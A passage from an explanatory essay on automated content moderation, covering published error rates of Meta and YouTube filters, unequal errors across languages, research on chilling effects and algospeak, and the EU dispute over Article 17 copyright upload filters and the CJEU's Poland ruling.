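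People often repost the same child abuse images. Meta says its services sent the American clearing house over 2 million reports about shared or re-shared photos and videos of abuse in the last quarter of 2025. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) calculates that companies reported each identical file 2.09 times on average in 2023, so about half of the reports concerned a file that somebody had already reported. Hash matching can catch these repeats but not the first copies. The count includes memes and pictures that people shared in disgust, so not every repeat was a new act of abuse by the person who posted it, but each one exposes the child in the picture again.

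Victims of intimate image abuse face the same problem, and AI tools can now produce such images of anybody. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied the forum 4chan in spring 2025, after MrDeepfakes, a major site for sexual deepfakes, closed and the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act against such material. The study used a synthetic control, a weighted combination of comparison series, to estimate how many posts 4chan's section for adult requests would otherwise have had. The actual number rose well above the estimate. The rise doesn't measure deepfakes directly, because the section also carries requests unrelated to AI and 4chan had been offline for part of April, but it does suggest that demand moves when one source closes. A filter on Facebook keeps a victim's colleagues from seeing the picture there, which may matter most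 to her, but it cannot stop a stranger from making a new one elsewhere.

The Oversight Board considered the harm from filter mistakes in its decision about an Instagram post on breast cancer symptoms, which software had removed for nudity. It accepted that automated removal may be necessary for child abuse images and intimate images posted without consent, because these images cause immediate and irreparable harm. For ordinary adult nudity, it considered automation without safeguards disproportionate. This distinction is hard to automate because a nudity classifier detects much the same features in a medical photograph and a stolen intimate one.

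### What published error rates can show

In the last quarter of 2024, Meta took action on 66.6 million items for adult nudity or sexual activity. Users appealed 3.1 million of these actions, and Meta restored 1.39 million items. The restored items equal 2% of all actions and 45% of appeals, but neither percentage is a sound measure of the error rate.

Meta's *Restored content* (2022) explains that the company also restores posts that nobody appealed, for instance when one successful appeal reveals the same mistake in many copies of a post. Some restorations don't correct a mistake, as when a malicious link becomes harmless. A post removed in December may be restored in January, so the three numbers don't cover the same group of posts. Meta's *Appealed content* warns that people appeal for many reasons. Users didn't appeal more than 95% of the actions on nudity, and those who didn't appeal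 may have broken the rule, not cared, or not known they could appeal. The 2% is therefore best read as a rough minimum.

YouTube's experience in 2020 was more revealing because its practice changed suddenly. When the pandemic sent reviewers home, the company let software remove many videos without the usual human check. It removed about 11 million between April and June, roughly double the usual number. Uploaders appealed about 320,000 of these removals and won half of the appeals, whereas they normally won fewer than a quarter. In September YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing back human reviewers. It said it had accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in order to remove as much forbidden material as possible, which amounts to setting a high C_fn in the cost rule. The figures show that the software made more mistakes than the usual mixture of software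 and people, but its error rate can't be calculated from them because users appealed only about 3% of the removals.

The DSA requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated tools, but any rate calculated from successful complaints has the same weakness. Independent bodies see even fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA. In cases where it could review the content, it overturned more than half of the decisions on adult nudity and about two-thirds of those on restricted goods and services (*Transparency Report*, 2025). These cases came from people determined enough to take a dispute outside the platform, and some complained about posts the platform had left up. The results can't be extended to all moderation decisions, but they do show that many determined complainants are right.

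Sampling is a better method because it doesn't depend on anyone appealing. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company draws a sample of the posts it has removed and has people label each one again, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, up from just over 90% and 87% in the third quarter of 2025. About one removal in twelve was still wrong by Meta's own standards.

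These percentages mix very different kinds of content. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) points out that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million spam posts with 92% precision and 8 million incitement posts with 70% precision, its overall precision would be 91%, even though three in ten incitement removals were wrong. Meta calculates precision for each type of harm before it adds up the wrong removals, so it has the figures that matter most for political speech, but its headline number doesn't include them.

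Quarterly averages can also hide brief failures. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during a "very brief" part of the last quarter of 2025. The average for that quarter understates the risk of a mistake for users who posted while the bug was active. Meta's enforcement report also has no figures on restored accounts, pages or groups, so it doesn't show how often suspensions like the one that hit No Kings are reversed.

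None of these figures separates posts blocked before publication from posts removed afterwards, and they give little information about what filters miss. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* reports that in child sexual exploitation cases, Meta reversed 3.1% of its content takedowns in 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2024, while Pinterest reversed 12.8% of its account terminations in 2023. No company in the survey published an estimate of how much it had failed to find, so a low reversal rate could come from a filter that catches nearly everything or from one that catches only the obvious cases.

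### Unequal errors

A filter that is equally accurate for two groups can still treat them unequally. Suppose it blocks 0.1% of permitted posts and 95% of forbidden ones in both groups. If 0.5% of posts in the first group and 0.05% in the second break the rule, then 83% of blocked posts in the first group are forbidden, compared with 32% in the second. A permitted post is equally likely to be blocked in either group. But if the platform suspends accounts after a few blocks, most of the people it suspends in the second group may be innocent.

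Accuracy also differs in practice. According to the EFF, documents leaked by the former Meta employee Frances Haugen showed that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, since deleting 77% of all peaceful Arabic posts would have removed most of Arabic Facebook. On the imaginary platform with a base rate of 0.5%, a filter would have the same precision if it wrongly flagged only 1.6% of permitted posts. Even with that low error rate, more than three in four of the users whose posts were deleted as terrorist would have done nothing wrong.

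The figure is several years old. Quartz reports that a later human rights review of Meta's conduct during the 2021 fighting between Israelis and Palestinians found "greater over-enforcement" of Arabic content, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. As a result, Hebrew speakers had fewer posts wrongly removed but also got less protection from incitement.

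Rules can produce unequal errors even when the software applies them correctly. Meta forbids pictures of women's bare breasts, with a few exceptions. In July 2024 an Instagram user posted a picture of two Himba women from Namibia in traditional dress, which leaves the breasts bare. A nudity classifier removed it, and a human reviewer confirmed the removal. In *Ban on Showing Indigenous Nudity Disproportionately Limits Expression*, the Oversight Board overturned the decision because such nudity is an accepted part of Himba custom. Meta had an unpublished exception that could have covered the picture, but the ordinary reviewer did not apply it.

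This case also shows a limit of Meta's precision figure. If the company had drawn the Himba picture in its sample, a reviewer following the usual guidelines would probably have labelled the removal correct. Human review of a sample can catch the software's mistakes, but not those caused by the rule or its usual interpretation. Those mistakes fall hardest on groups that the people who wrote the rule did not have in mind.

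### Advertisement tests

Outsiders can measure how often filters miss banned content by submitting test advertisements, because platforms screen advertisements before display and a tester can withdraw approved ones before anyone sees them. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted to Facebook eight Burmese-language advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar. Facebook approved all eight. Before the 2024 American election, the group submitted eight advertisements containing false voting information or threats. TikTok approved four, although it bans all political advertising, and Facebook approved one.

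Such tests are valuable because the testers know the right answer in advance, but the samples are tiny. The first test is still strong evidence that Facebook's screening barely worked for such Burmese advertisements at that time, because screening that stopped half of them would have approved eight out of eight only once in 256 attempts. One approval out of eight is much less informative, since it is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from under 1% to slightly above 50%. The testers also chose the wording, so their sample doesn't represent the forbidden advertisements that real advertisers submit.

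These tests also do not detect wrong rejections. *Perils and promise providing information on sexual and reproductive health* reports that the same Facebook review system, which combines automated and human review, often rejected legitimate information about abortion or contraception as adult, controversial or illegal. This affected Nurse Nisa, a WhatsApp chatbot that gives advice on sexual and reproductive health in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The project depended on advertising, and use of the chatbot dropped sharply when the advertisements stopped.

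Facebook can't fix both problems by moving a single threshold. It would need either a filter that better distinguishes health advice from hate speech, particularly in languages such as Burmese, or separate thresholds for different subjects.

### Meta's claim for its new models

Meta says its newer AI systems are better at telling violations from permitted posts. In a statement quoted by Dupré, the company says that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10% more violations. If true, this reduces both kinds of error in the cost rule, wrongful enforcement and missed violations, which changing the threshold alone could not do. Meta's precision figures for 2026 also suggest improvement, though they cover all of its enforcement, not just the new models.

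Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI moderation systems remove posts they shouldn't, miss nuance, and do worse outside English. They said users struggle to get these mistakes corrected, even if they know somebody at the company. heise online reports similar earlier criticism inside Meta that the language models had blocked harmless content or made it invisible. Some staff also suggested that opaque AI systems can hide contentious decisions, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Meta called claims of political bias baseless.

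Both accounts may be accurate. Suppose that human reviewers made ten mistakes per hundred decisions in every language, and that the new system makes eight in the languages that account for 90% of posts and fifteen in the others. Its average is 8.7 mistakes, 13% fewer than before, but users of the other languages face 50% more mistakes. Employees who handle complaints would mostly see the failures, even though the test showed an overall improvement. Meta has not published the results by language that would show whether this is happening.

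A platform can make more mistakes in total even if its error rate falls. Language models cost less than human reviewers, so a platform may use them to judge posts that nobody would have checked before. If each decision is 13% less likely to be wrong, total mistakes still rise once the platform makes over about 15% more decisions.

The evidence of more wrong removals is also thin. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. But the group can record only the cases it hears about, and it would hear about more as it became better known. The takedowns may also have causes other than the new models. Employees have a closer view, but many of their colleagues lost their jobs because of the programme, and satisfied employees had less reason to talk to a newspaper.

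Meta's measurements deserve some caution too. The company credits language models with a fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of content views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But in March it announced that it was starting to use AI to measure how common forbidden content is, and that its next reports would reflect the change. If a model that removes nudity and a model that counts what remains miss the same pictures, the measured amount will fall more than the real amount.

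## How screening changes what people say

Filters can discourage people from submitting posts in the first place. If a filter blocks a nurse's video about contraception, the nurse may decide not to make another. This is a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech because they fear a sanction, a block or being watched. The error rates that platforms publish omit this effect because they cover only submitted posts, and a platform has no record of a video that was never made.

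The law professor Frederick Schauer wrote the standard legal definition of a chilling effect in 1978. It occurs when a government regulation deters people from protected activity that the regulation does not specifically target (quoted in Bedi 2021, *The Myth of the Chilling Effect*). Someone who decides against posting a death threat is therefore not chilled, because the rule is meant to deter threats. Schauer was writing about governments, but a company's filter can deter people in the same way.

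A block stops a post after someone submits it, while a chill keeps them from submitting it. In Bickel's terms, a filter can both freeze and chill, because it blocks one video and may discourage the next. Chilled people sometimes soften what they say instead of staying silent. Bedi imagines a woman who wants to call a colleague a misogynist but, worried about a rule against harmful remarks, tells him instead that he is not a good guy.

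### Why people might hold back

The simplest explanation is fear of a penalty. Platforms can punish the account as well as block the post, so one mistake can threaten years of work. Suppose a woman earns $30,000 a year from her channel and thinks a video about drug safety has a 1 in 500 chance of getting the channel closed. Her expected loss is $60 in the first year alone. If the video would earn $40, she is better off skipping it, even though it would almost certainly have gone through.

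Uncertainty adds to the fear. She can't see the filter's threshold and may not know whether a rule about drugs covers safety advice. Her estimate of 1 in 500 is therefore a guess, and a cautious person will guess high.

Being watched can affect people even when no one threatens them. In *The Conforming Effect*, Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov draw on social psychology to argue that surveillance makes people conform to what they think their group's norms are, even without realising it. An upload filter inspects every post, including those it lets through.

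In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) bases a general theory of chilling effects on conformity. Penney objects that Schauer's account assumes people calculate their legal risks and covers only silence. Penney argues that people who are unsure what is allowed follow the local norm, and that they mostly keep talking but say more conventional things. Chen (2026), reviewing Penney's later book on the subject in *Book review*, compares the effect to passengers queuing at a bus stop although nothing obliges them to.

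In *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Penney names four things that strengthen a chill: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at the individual, and the power of whoever makes it. On this account, a personal warning from a large platform should chill people a good deal, and a filter that nobody notices should have almost no effect. Respondents to Penney's earlier survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, said in response to hypothetical scenarios that personal legal notices and government surveillance would hold them back most, which fits this prediction.

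The theory is hard to refute, though. Penney says that pressure often makes people more polite, but that members of an abusive group may conform to that group and become more abusive. Silence, politeness and abuse are all consistent with the theory, so it predicts little unless a researcher establishes beforehand which group people identify with.

### Clear rules and vague ones

Software might reduce the chilling effect if uncertainty causes much of it. A filter with a published list of banned words treats the same post the same way every time, while human moderators enforcing a ban on "offensive" posts may disagree with one another. A filter that blocks an upload immediately, shows the reason and imposes no penalty lets the author fix the post and try again, which is probably less frightening than a removal and a warning a week later.

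Bedi tested part of this argument by offering 318 Americans $2 each to write a very negative review of a restaurant they had visited. One group had no restrictions, a second could not use ten listed words, such as "putrid" and "vile", and a third could not use foul, racially charged or offensive language. Anyone who broke a rule would lose the $2. In a trial run without restrictions, nobody had used the listed words or the forbidden kinds of language, so any change in the reviews would be a chilling effect.

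Text-analysis software gave the unrestricted reviews an average tone score of 24, where a higher score is more positive. The average was 29 under the word list and 35 under the vague ban. The restricted reviews contained about as many negative words as the unrestricted ones, and outside readers found them equally persuasive. Bedi concludes that the restrictions changed the tone of the reviews but not their message.

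The experiment doesn't establish the case for clear rules, although the scores rise in the order that defenders of such rules would expect. By Bedi's figures, the gap between the word list and the vague ban could easily be chance. Bedi reports a significant gap between the word list and no restriction, but the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Only the effect of the vague ban looks solid. Participants also had to write at least 75 characters to be paid, so the study could not show whether a vague rule makes people give up on writing.

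Real filters have hidden thresholds and long policies, so they are seldom as clear as Bedi's word list. Publishing the exact thresholds would help honest users, but also spammers.

### People who feel watched

Unwritten posts leave no record, so researchers can't count them. They can ask people whether they held back, but the privacy scholar Daniel Solove has pointed out that if those answers were accepted at face value, anyone could prove a chilling effect by claiming one. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, notes that the US Supreme Court turned away challenges to government surveillance in 1972 and 2013 partly for this reason. In the 2013 case, it called the plaintiffs' fears "too speculative".

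Penney avoided the problem by measuring what people read. In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, which showed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Penney compared the level and trend of traffic before and after that June for 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that might worry a reader who felt watched, such as terrorist groups and their techniques. Together, the articles had more than 81 million page views. *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports a drop of nearly 30%. The longer-term trend also changed.

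A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the disclosures from that of other events that summer, but a study of Google searches in 41 countries also found fewer searches for sensitive terms. Together, the two studies are good evidence that surveillance discourages lawful reading. They are weaker evidence about upload filters, because the readers feared a government and no software blocked anything.

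In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues report a randomised experiment with 827 Swiss internet users. Every three days for six weeks, participants saw a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, such as dating or health apps. Each time, they had a 70% chance of seeing versions that drew attention to data tracking. They then said how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online.

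Participants were 0.17 points less comfortable, on a five-point scale, when they had just read about tracking. They were also less willing to search for information on the topic or answer a personal question about it. But people who happened to get more reminders about tracking over the six weeks were not clearly less comfortable overall, apart from a small difference in searching. The effect may therefore be short-lived, and feeling less comfortable does not necessarily lead someone to delete a draft.

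Festic and colleagues also summarise two studies that come closer to filtering. Stoycheff (2023) showed 540 Americans a website with either a tracking notice or a sign of content moderation. Both deterred people, but only the tracking notice led to what Stoycheff called "problematic chilling effects". Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined over 7 million comments on ten Facebook pages of German parties and news outlets, before and after a German law against online hate speech took effect. The share of comments deleted rose slightly for two months, but people did not comment less or in a different tone. The law concerned removal after publication, and new commenters could have replaced cautious ones who left without changing the total. Even so, these results count against the idea that any moderation silences large numbers of people.

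Fear of other users may matter more than fear of the platform. For *Conformity and Silence* (2025), Morales and Samahita asked Americans about gender and race in experiments in 2021 and 2023. Participants who knew their answers might be published expressed less conservative views. No filter was involved, so when a survey finds people avoiding politics online, moderation isn't necessarily the cause.

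### After Facebook deletes a comment

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), the largest study of automated moderation, analysed 412 million Facebook comments by adult American users from the summer of 2022. It used Facebook's own data, and Cheng worked at Meta. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments from the default view if they scored above one threshold. If they scored above a higher threshold, it deleted them immediately and warned the people who wrote them.

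Comments just above the deletion threshold are nearly the same as those just below it, so comparing what their authors did next comes close to an experiment. The match between score and deletion was imperfect, since users could report a low-scoring comment and other systems could spare a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold / jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

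If crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and, on average, reduced comments by two, the effect of a deletion would be a reduction of four comments. The table shows the actual results for people with no recent violation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each row covers the whole period since the deletion.

| Days since deletion | Change in posts and comments | Change in comments that Facebook hid or deleted |
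|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| 14 | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) |
| 21 | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) |
| 28 | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

Users just below the threshold commented about 13 times on average in the first week and had 0.23 comments hidden or deleted. A deletion therefore cut their activity by about a third and their apparent rule-breaking by half. The drop in activity was no longer statistically significant after three weeks, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted the full four weeks. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. This is the most likely reading, though the four-week estimate for comments is too imprecise to rule out a lasting drop.

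Most of this is the deterrence the rule is meant to produce, not a chilling effect. But the study counted only the rule-breaking that Facebook's systems caught, so users who had learned to disguise threats would look the same as users who had stopped making them. It also did not separate people who had made threats from people whose jokes the classifier had misread, and the second group's reaction matters most for lawful speech.

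Facebook hid some comments without warning the people who wrote them, and this had no detectable effect on those people. This fits the idea that people react to being told about a restriction. However, the hidden comments had lower scores than the deleted ones, so the two groups differed in more than whether the author was warned.

Deleting a comment from a thread with up to 20 comments also led to about 13 fewer later comments than the 28 that a similar thread would have received. Facebook would have hidden or deleted only about one of those 13. Other users also wrote fewer comments, even though they had no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, so fear can't explain the drop, and they probably had less to argue about. A filter can evidently reduce lawful speech without making anyone afraid to speak, and whether that is a loss depends on the value of the argument.

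### Coded spelling

Many people keep posting about a subject but disguise the words, a practice known as algospeak. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) surveys users about the disguises they have seen and used, and sorts them by method. Some people replace letters with symbols or put spaces inside a word. Others change a word's sound, so that "drugs" becomes "droogs" and "sexy" becomes "seggsy", or swap in another word, such as "unalive" for "dead". "LGBT" can become "leg booty".

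Algospeak is evidence that users believe in a filter and change their language because of it, but it is much weaker evidence about the filter itself. Survey respondents were asked how well each disguise works, but users can't see how the same video would have done with ordinary spelling. If a video about being "unalive" reaches a large audience, its author may credit the spelling when the plain word would have done just as well. Users can therefore censor themselves to avoid a rule the platform doesn't have.

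Counting the users who stay silent misses those who switch to coded words, such as "leg booty" for "LGBTQ". Coded words can harm readers, such as a teenager who searches for advice on drugs and misses a video that never uses the word. They can also harm other speakers if a platform adds them to its filter and starts catching people who use them innocently.

Festic and colleagues summarise a survey in which between 20% and 45% of 1,202 Swiss internet users said they held back online, depending on the activity. The question was about data tracking rather than AI screening, and self-reports may not match what people actually do.

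### Who holds back most

Penalties deter people more when they have more to lose. A sex educator who lives off one account can't ignore a warning, but a spammer with a hundred disposable accounts can. Penalties may therefore deter careful users with something useful to say more than the people a platform most wants to stop.

People whose posts a filter often misjudges have more reason to worry. The leaked Facebook documents suggested that most deletions of supposedly terrorist posts in Arabic were mistakes. If so, an Arabic speaker who avoids writing about a war is responding sensibly to the risk of wrongful deletion.

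It is unclear whether screening affects some social groups more than others. In the Swiss experiment, women, older people and people without a degree felt less comfortable sharing opinions online. The gap between women and men was 0.36 points, about twice the effect of a reminder about tracking. But the reminders did not clearly affect any of these groups more than others. The differences existed before the reminders, and filters are only one possible cause.

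The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement* argues, against critics of Canada's planned online harms law, that rules against abuse can lead people, especially women, to speak more. The claim is about legislation, but it could also hold for filters. A woman who expects threats under everything she writes may start posting again once software blocks them.

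## The European dispute over copyright upload filters

The EU has tried to require copyright filtering while preventing its mistakes. Its 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market obliges large platforms to do their best to keep unlicensed works off their services, but also requires that lawful uploads stay available. Poland asked the CJEU to annul the blocking duty, arguing that platforms could not carry it out without blocking lawful posts. The court upheld the law but interpreted it to let filters block much less than some of the law's supporters wanted. Critics doubt that any filter can meet even this narrower requirement.

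### The value gap and Article 13

From 2015, record companies and other rightholders complained that sites such as YouTube earned a great deal from advertising next to copyrighted works but passed very little of it on to them. Streaming services such as Spotify paid them far more, although many listeners treated the two kinds of site as interchangeable. Rightholders called the shortfall the "value gap".

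Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe later advised the court in Poland's case as Advocate General, an official who proposes a ruling that the judges are free to reject. In his opinion, published with the CJEU's *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), he traces the complaint to legal uncertainty over whether a platform needed its own licence for a song that a user had uploaded, or whether the safe harbour protected the platform. Some platforms therefore refused to buy licences. Others bought them, but rightholders said they could not bargain with these platforms as equals.

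In September 2016 the European Commission proposed a directive to strengthen rightholders' position. Article 13 of the draft would have required platforms to use automated content recognition, which some had already adopted voluntarily. The draft let users complain about a block but had no provision to protect lawful uses of copyrighted works, such as quotation and parody.

Opponents called the proposal the "meme ban" because many memes reuse a photograph or a film still (Kornelius 2023, *Prior filtering obligations after Case C-401/19*). More broadly, they worried that a filter could identify a song but not the reason somebody used it. The European Parliament rejected a first version in July 2018, and the street protests grew. Hundreds of thousands of people took part, according to *Article 17*, a review Wolters Kluwer published on the directive's fifth anniversary.

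Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, replied that filters already existed and that the law would add rights for users. He had a point, since YouTube had run Content ID for more than a decade and the Electronic Commerce Directive did not require platforms to consider uploaders' objections. But a company that filters by choice can loosen its filter at any time, whereas under the new law a platform that loosened its filter too far could become liable for what got through.

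Parliament approved the final text on 26 March 2019, and the Council, where national governments vote, approved it on 16 April. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Sweden voted against, and three other states abstained. Germany voted in favour but recorded its concerns in a statement. By then Article 13 had become Article 17 and had gained most of its protections for users.

### Article 17, clause by clause

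Suppose a comedian uploads a forty-second sketch that mocks a pop star's comeback. The star's three-minute hit plays in the background for twelve seconds. The record label has not licensed the song to the platform and has sent the platform a fingerprint of the recording.

Article 17 applies to services whose main purposes include giving the public access to large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by users, and that organise and promote this material for profit. The directive excludes non-profit encyclopedias, open-source software sites, online marketplaces and private cloud storage, among others.

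Paragraphs 1 and 3 settle the old uncertainty in the rightholders' favour. When a platform gives the public access to a user's upload, the platform itself is using the work, so it needs a licence and cannot rely on the safe harbour. If the sketch infringes copyright, the label can sue the platform as well as the comedian. Under paragraph 2, the platform's licence also covers its users, unless they act commercially and earn significant revenue. A platform with more licences therefore needs to block fewer uploads.

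The label may refuse to license the song, however. Paragraph 4 then makes the platform liable unless it can show that it did all of the following:

- It made its best efforts to obtain a licence.
- It made its best efforts, "in accordance with high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep off its service the specific works that rightholders had identified.
- It acted quickly to remove works after a sufficiently detailed notice, and made its best efforts to stop people from uploading them again.

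Paragraph 5 adjusts these duties to the size and audience of the service, the type of works, and the cost of suitable tools. Paragraph 6 reduces them for services that are less than three years old and have a turnover below €10 million. Such services only have to seek licences and remove works after a notice, but they must also try to prevent re-uploads once they have more than five million visitors a month.

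Paragraph 7 protects users by requiring that cooperation between platforms and rightholders not prevent people from seeing uploads that don't infringe copyright, including those that a copyright exception allows. Member states must let users rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, which were previously optional. In Deckmyn v Vandersteen (2014), the CJEU defined parody as something that evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and that expresses humour or mockery. Fingerprint matching can detect twelve seconds of the song in the comedian's sketch, but it can't determine whether the sketch is mockery.

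Under paragraph 8, the article must not lead to a general monitoring obligation. Paragraph 9 requires platforms to offer an effective complaints procedure, handle complaints without undue delay, and have a person review decisions to block or remove an upload. Rightholders must justify their requests for blocking. Member states must also provide out-of-court dispute settlement and access to a judge. Paragraph 10 required the Commission to consult platforms, rightholders and users' organisations and then issue guidance.

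Paragraph 4 encourages the platform to block the sketch, since the fingerprint matches and the label could sue, but paragraph 7 forbids the block if the sketch is a lawful parody.

### Poland's challenge

Poland sued in May 2019. It argued that platforms would have to examine every upload in advance, that only automated tools could do this, and that those tools would block lawful posts. It also warned that a post might no longer be of any interest by the time a platform restored it.

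Parliament and the Council denied that Article 17 restricted expression, and said that any restriction would not be the legislature's doing. The court rejected both arguments. It found that platforms had to review uploads in advance to avoid liability, and that large platforms could do this only with automated tools. At the hearing in November 2020, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. The court concluded that the restriction was a direct consequence of the law.

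The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows restrictions on expression if they are proportionate. Citing the ECtHR's judgment in Ahmet Yıldırım, the Court of Justice repeated that prior restraints are permissible only within a particularly tight legal framework. It added that safeguards matter even more when a machine applies the restriction. Poland had proposed a milder system, in which platforms would seek licences and remove works after a notice but would not have to prevent uploads. The court agreed that this would restrict speech less, but thought it would protect copyright less effectively.

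The court then held that Article 17 contained enough safeguards. The most important was paragraph 7, because it excludes measures that block lawful content at upload. Paragraph 4 requires only best efforts, whereas paragraph 7 "prescribes a specific result to be achieved". A platform can therefore comply with paragraph 4 even if an infringing video gets through, but if it blocks a lawful parody, it has not achieved the result paragraph 7 requires, however careful it was. When the two duties conflict, protecting lawful uploads should take priority. In the Advocate General's reading, the legislature considered blocking lawful content more serious than missing infringing content. Under the cost rule for filters, a platform should then block an upload only when it is considerably more than 50% sure that the upload infringes.

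Drawing on its 2012 Netlog ruling, the court also held that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content, and so could block lawful communications. Because of the ban on general monitoring, a platform also can't be required to block content if it would have to make its own independent assessment, taking the copyright exceptions into account, to decide that the content was unlawful. Deciding whether the comedian's sketch is a parody requires such an assessment, so Article 17 doesn't oblige the platform to block it at upload.

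France and Spain had defended the law on a different understanding, that platforms should block every upload containing an identified work and restore the lawful ones after a complaint. Poland read Article 17 the same way, which was why it wanted the court to annul it. The French and Spanish governments argued that infringing copies spread so fast that the harm to rightholders could be irreparable. The Advocate General accepted this for a newly released or unreleased film, but not for sketches and other reworkings that don't compete with the original. He pointed out that many users never complain, often because they don't know whether the law is on their side, and that a joke about this week's news may be worthless next week. He concluded that platforms must take users' rights into account before they block. The court relied on this part of his opinion and treated the complaints procedure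 as an additional safeguard for mistakes that still occur.

The court upheld Article 17 itself. It said expressly that it was not prejudging the national laws that implement the article or the measures platforms take to comply, so a badly designed filter can still be unlawful.

### Can any filter comply?

Critics reply that the court upheld the law by assuming a filter that doesn't exist. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, sets out the technical objection in *A closer look at the final Commission guidance*. Matching software suits the blocking duty, but it can't meet the duty to leave lawful uploads alone because it can't judge whether a use is legitimate. For the same reason, Poland had told the court that paragraph 7 was wishful thinking.

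The Advocate General proposed that platforms automatically block only uploads that are identical to a work or differ from it trivially, for instance because somebody changed the speed or mirrored the picture. Platforms could set the filter to ignore matches below a certain length or share, and let users declare that they were relying on an exception. A person would then check whether that claim was plausible. Rightholders could still have an unlicensed extract removed by sending a notice that explained why no exception applied. The Advocate General thought the law should rule out any type of filter that can't avoid a significant rate of wrong blocks.

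Even an exact copy can be lawful, though. The uploader may have bought a licence, or the work may be out of copyright, and neither fact is visible in the file. The Advocate General accepted that platforms would block such uploads and leave the uploaders to prove their right. He thought a negligible number of wrong blocks did not automatically breach paragraph 7, provided the error rate was as low as possible. The court named no acceptable rate. If paragraph 7 is read literally, the critics are right that no filter can guarantee the result it requires. The law becomes workable if platforms block only near-complete copies, but some infringing extracts then stay online until a rightholder objects.

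COMMUNIA points out that, as under the safe harbour, platforms have more to lose from publishing too much than from blocking too much. To remedy this, the Advocate General suggested in a footnote that respecting users' rights is part of a platform's best efforts, so a platform that ignores those rights should lose its protection from liability. The judges did not take up this suggestion. It would give the comedian's interests some weight in the platform's decisions, but only indirectly, since rightholders would be the ones able to sue.

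### Twelve seconds of a song

The Commission published its guidance on 4 June 2021, three days before the deadline for national laws and almost a year before the judgment. According to e-LAWnora's *Commission unveils Article 17 Guidance* (2021), a post on a copyright law blog, the guidance recommends that platforms limit automated blocking to "manifestly infringing" uploads, such as exact or merely technically altered copies of a whole work or a significant proportion of it. Other uploads should in principle go online, and a person can review them later if a rightholder sends a notice. These may include short extracts and creative reworkings, so the comedian's sketch should appear at once.

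The Commission added an exception that was not in its 2020 consultation paper. Rightholders may "earmark" works whose unauthorised appearance online could cause them significant economic harm, and platforms must then take particular care before publishing uploads containing those works. This may include a quick human check, for example of unreleased songs or highlights from a recent sports broadcast. A sketch that uses an earmarked hit might therefore have to wait for a reviewer.

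COMMUNIA objected that the guidance sets no real criteria for earmarking, so a cautious label could earmark its whole catalogue. A platform that disregards an earmark is presumed not to have made its best efforts until it proves otherwise, and COMMUNIA expected platforms to respond by blocking every match. The Advocate General also disagreed with the exception if it let rightholders block uploads that were not manifestly infringing merely by asserting economic harm. Cabrera Blázquez (2021), in *European Commission*, gives a more neutral summary, noting that the extra care should apply only to high risks of significant harm that rightholders have properly justified.

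The Commission's own example is easy to defend because a leaked song can lose much of its value before its release, and people are unlikely to parody a song they haven't heard. But the Commission did not limit earmarking to unreleased works. Its guidance also isn't legally binding, so a comedian could not enforce it against a platform.

Germany's Copyright Service Provider Act, which took effect in August 2021, presumes that an upload is lawful if it contains less than half of somebody else's work, combines it with other content, and uses only a small amount. For a sound recording or film, a small amount is up to fifteen seconds, provided that the uploader has no commercial purpose or earns only insignificant income. A user who needs a longer extract or earns more can instead mark the upload as legally permitted, for instance as a parody.

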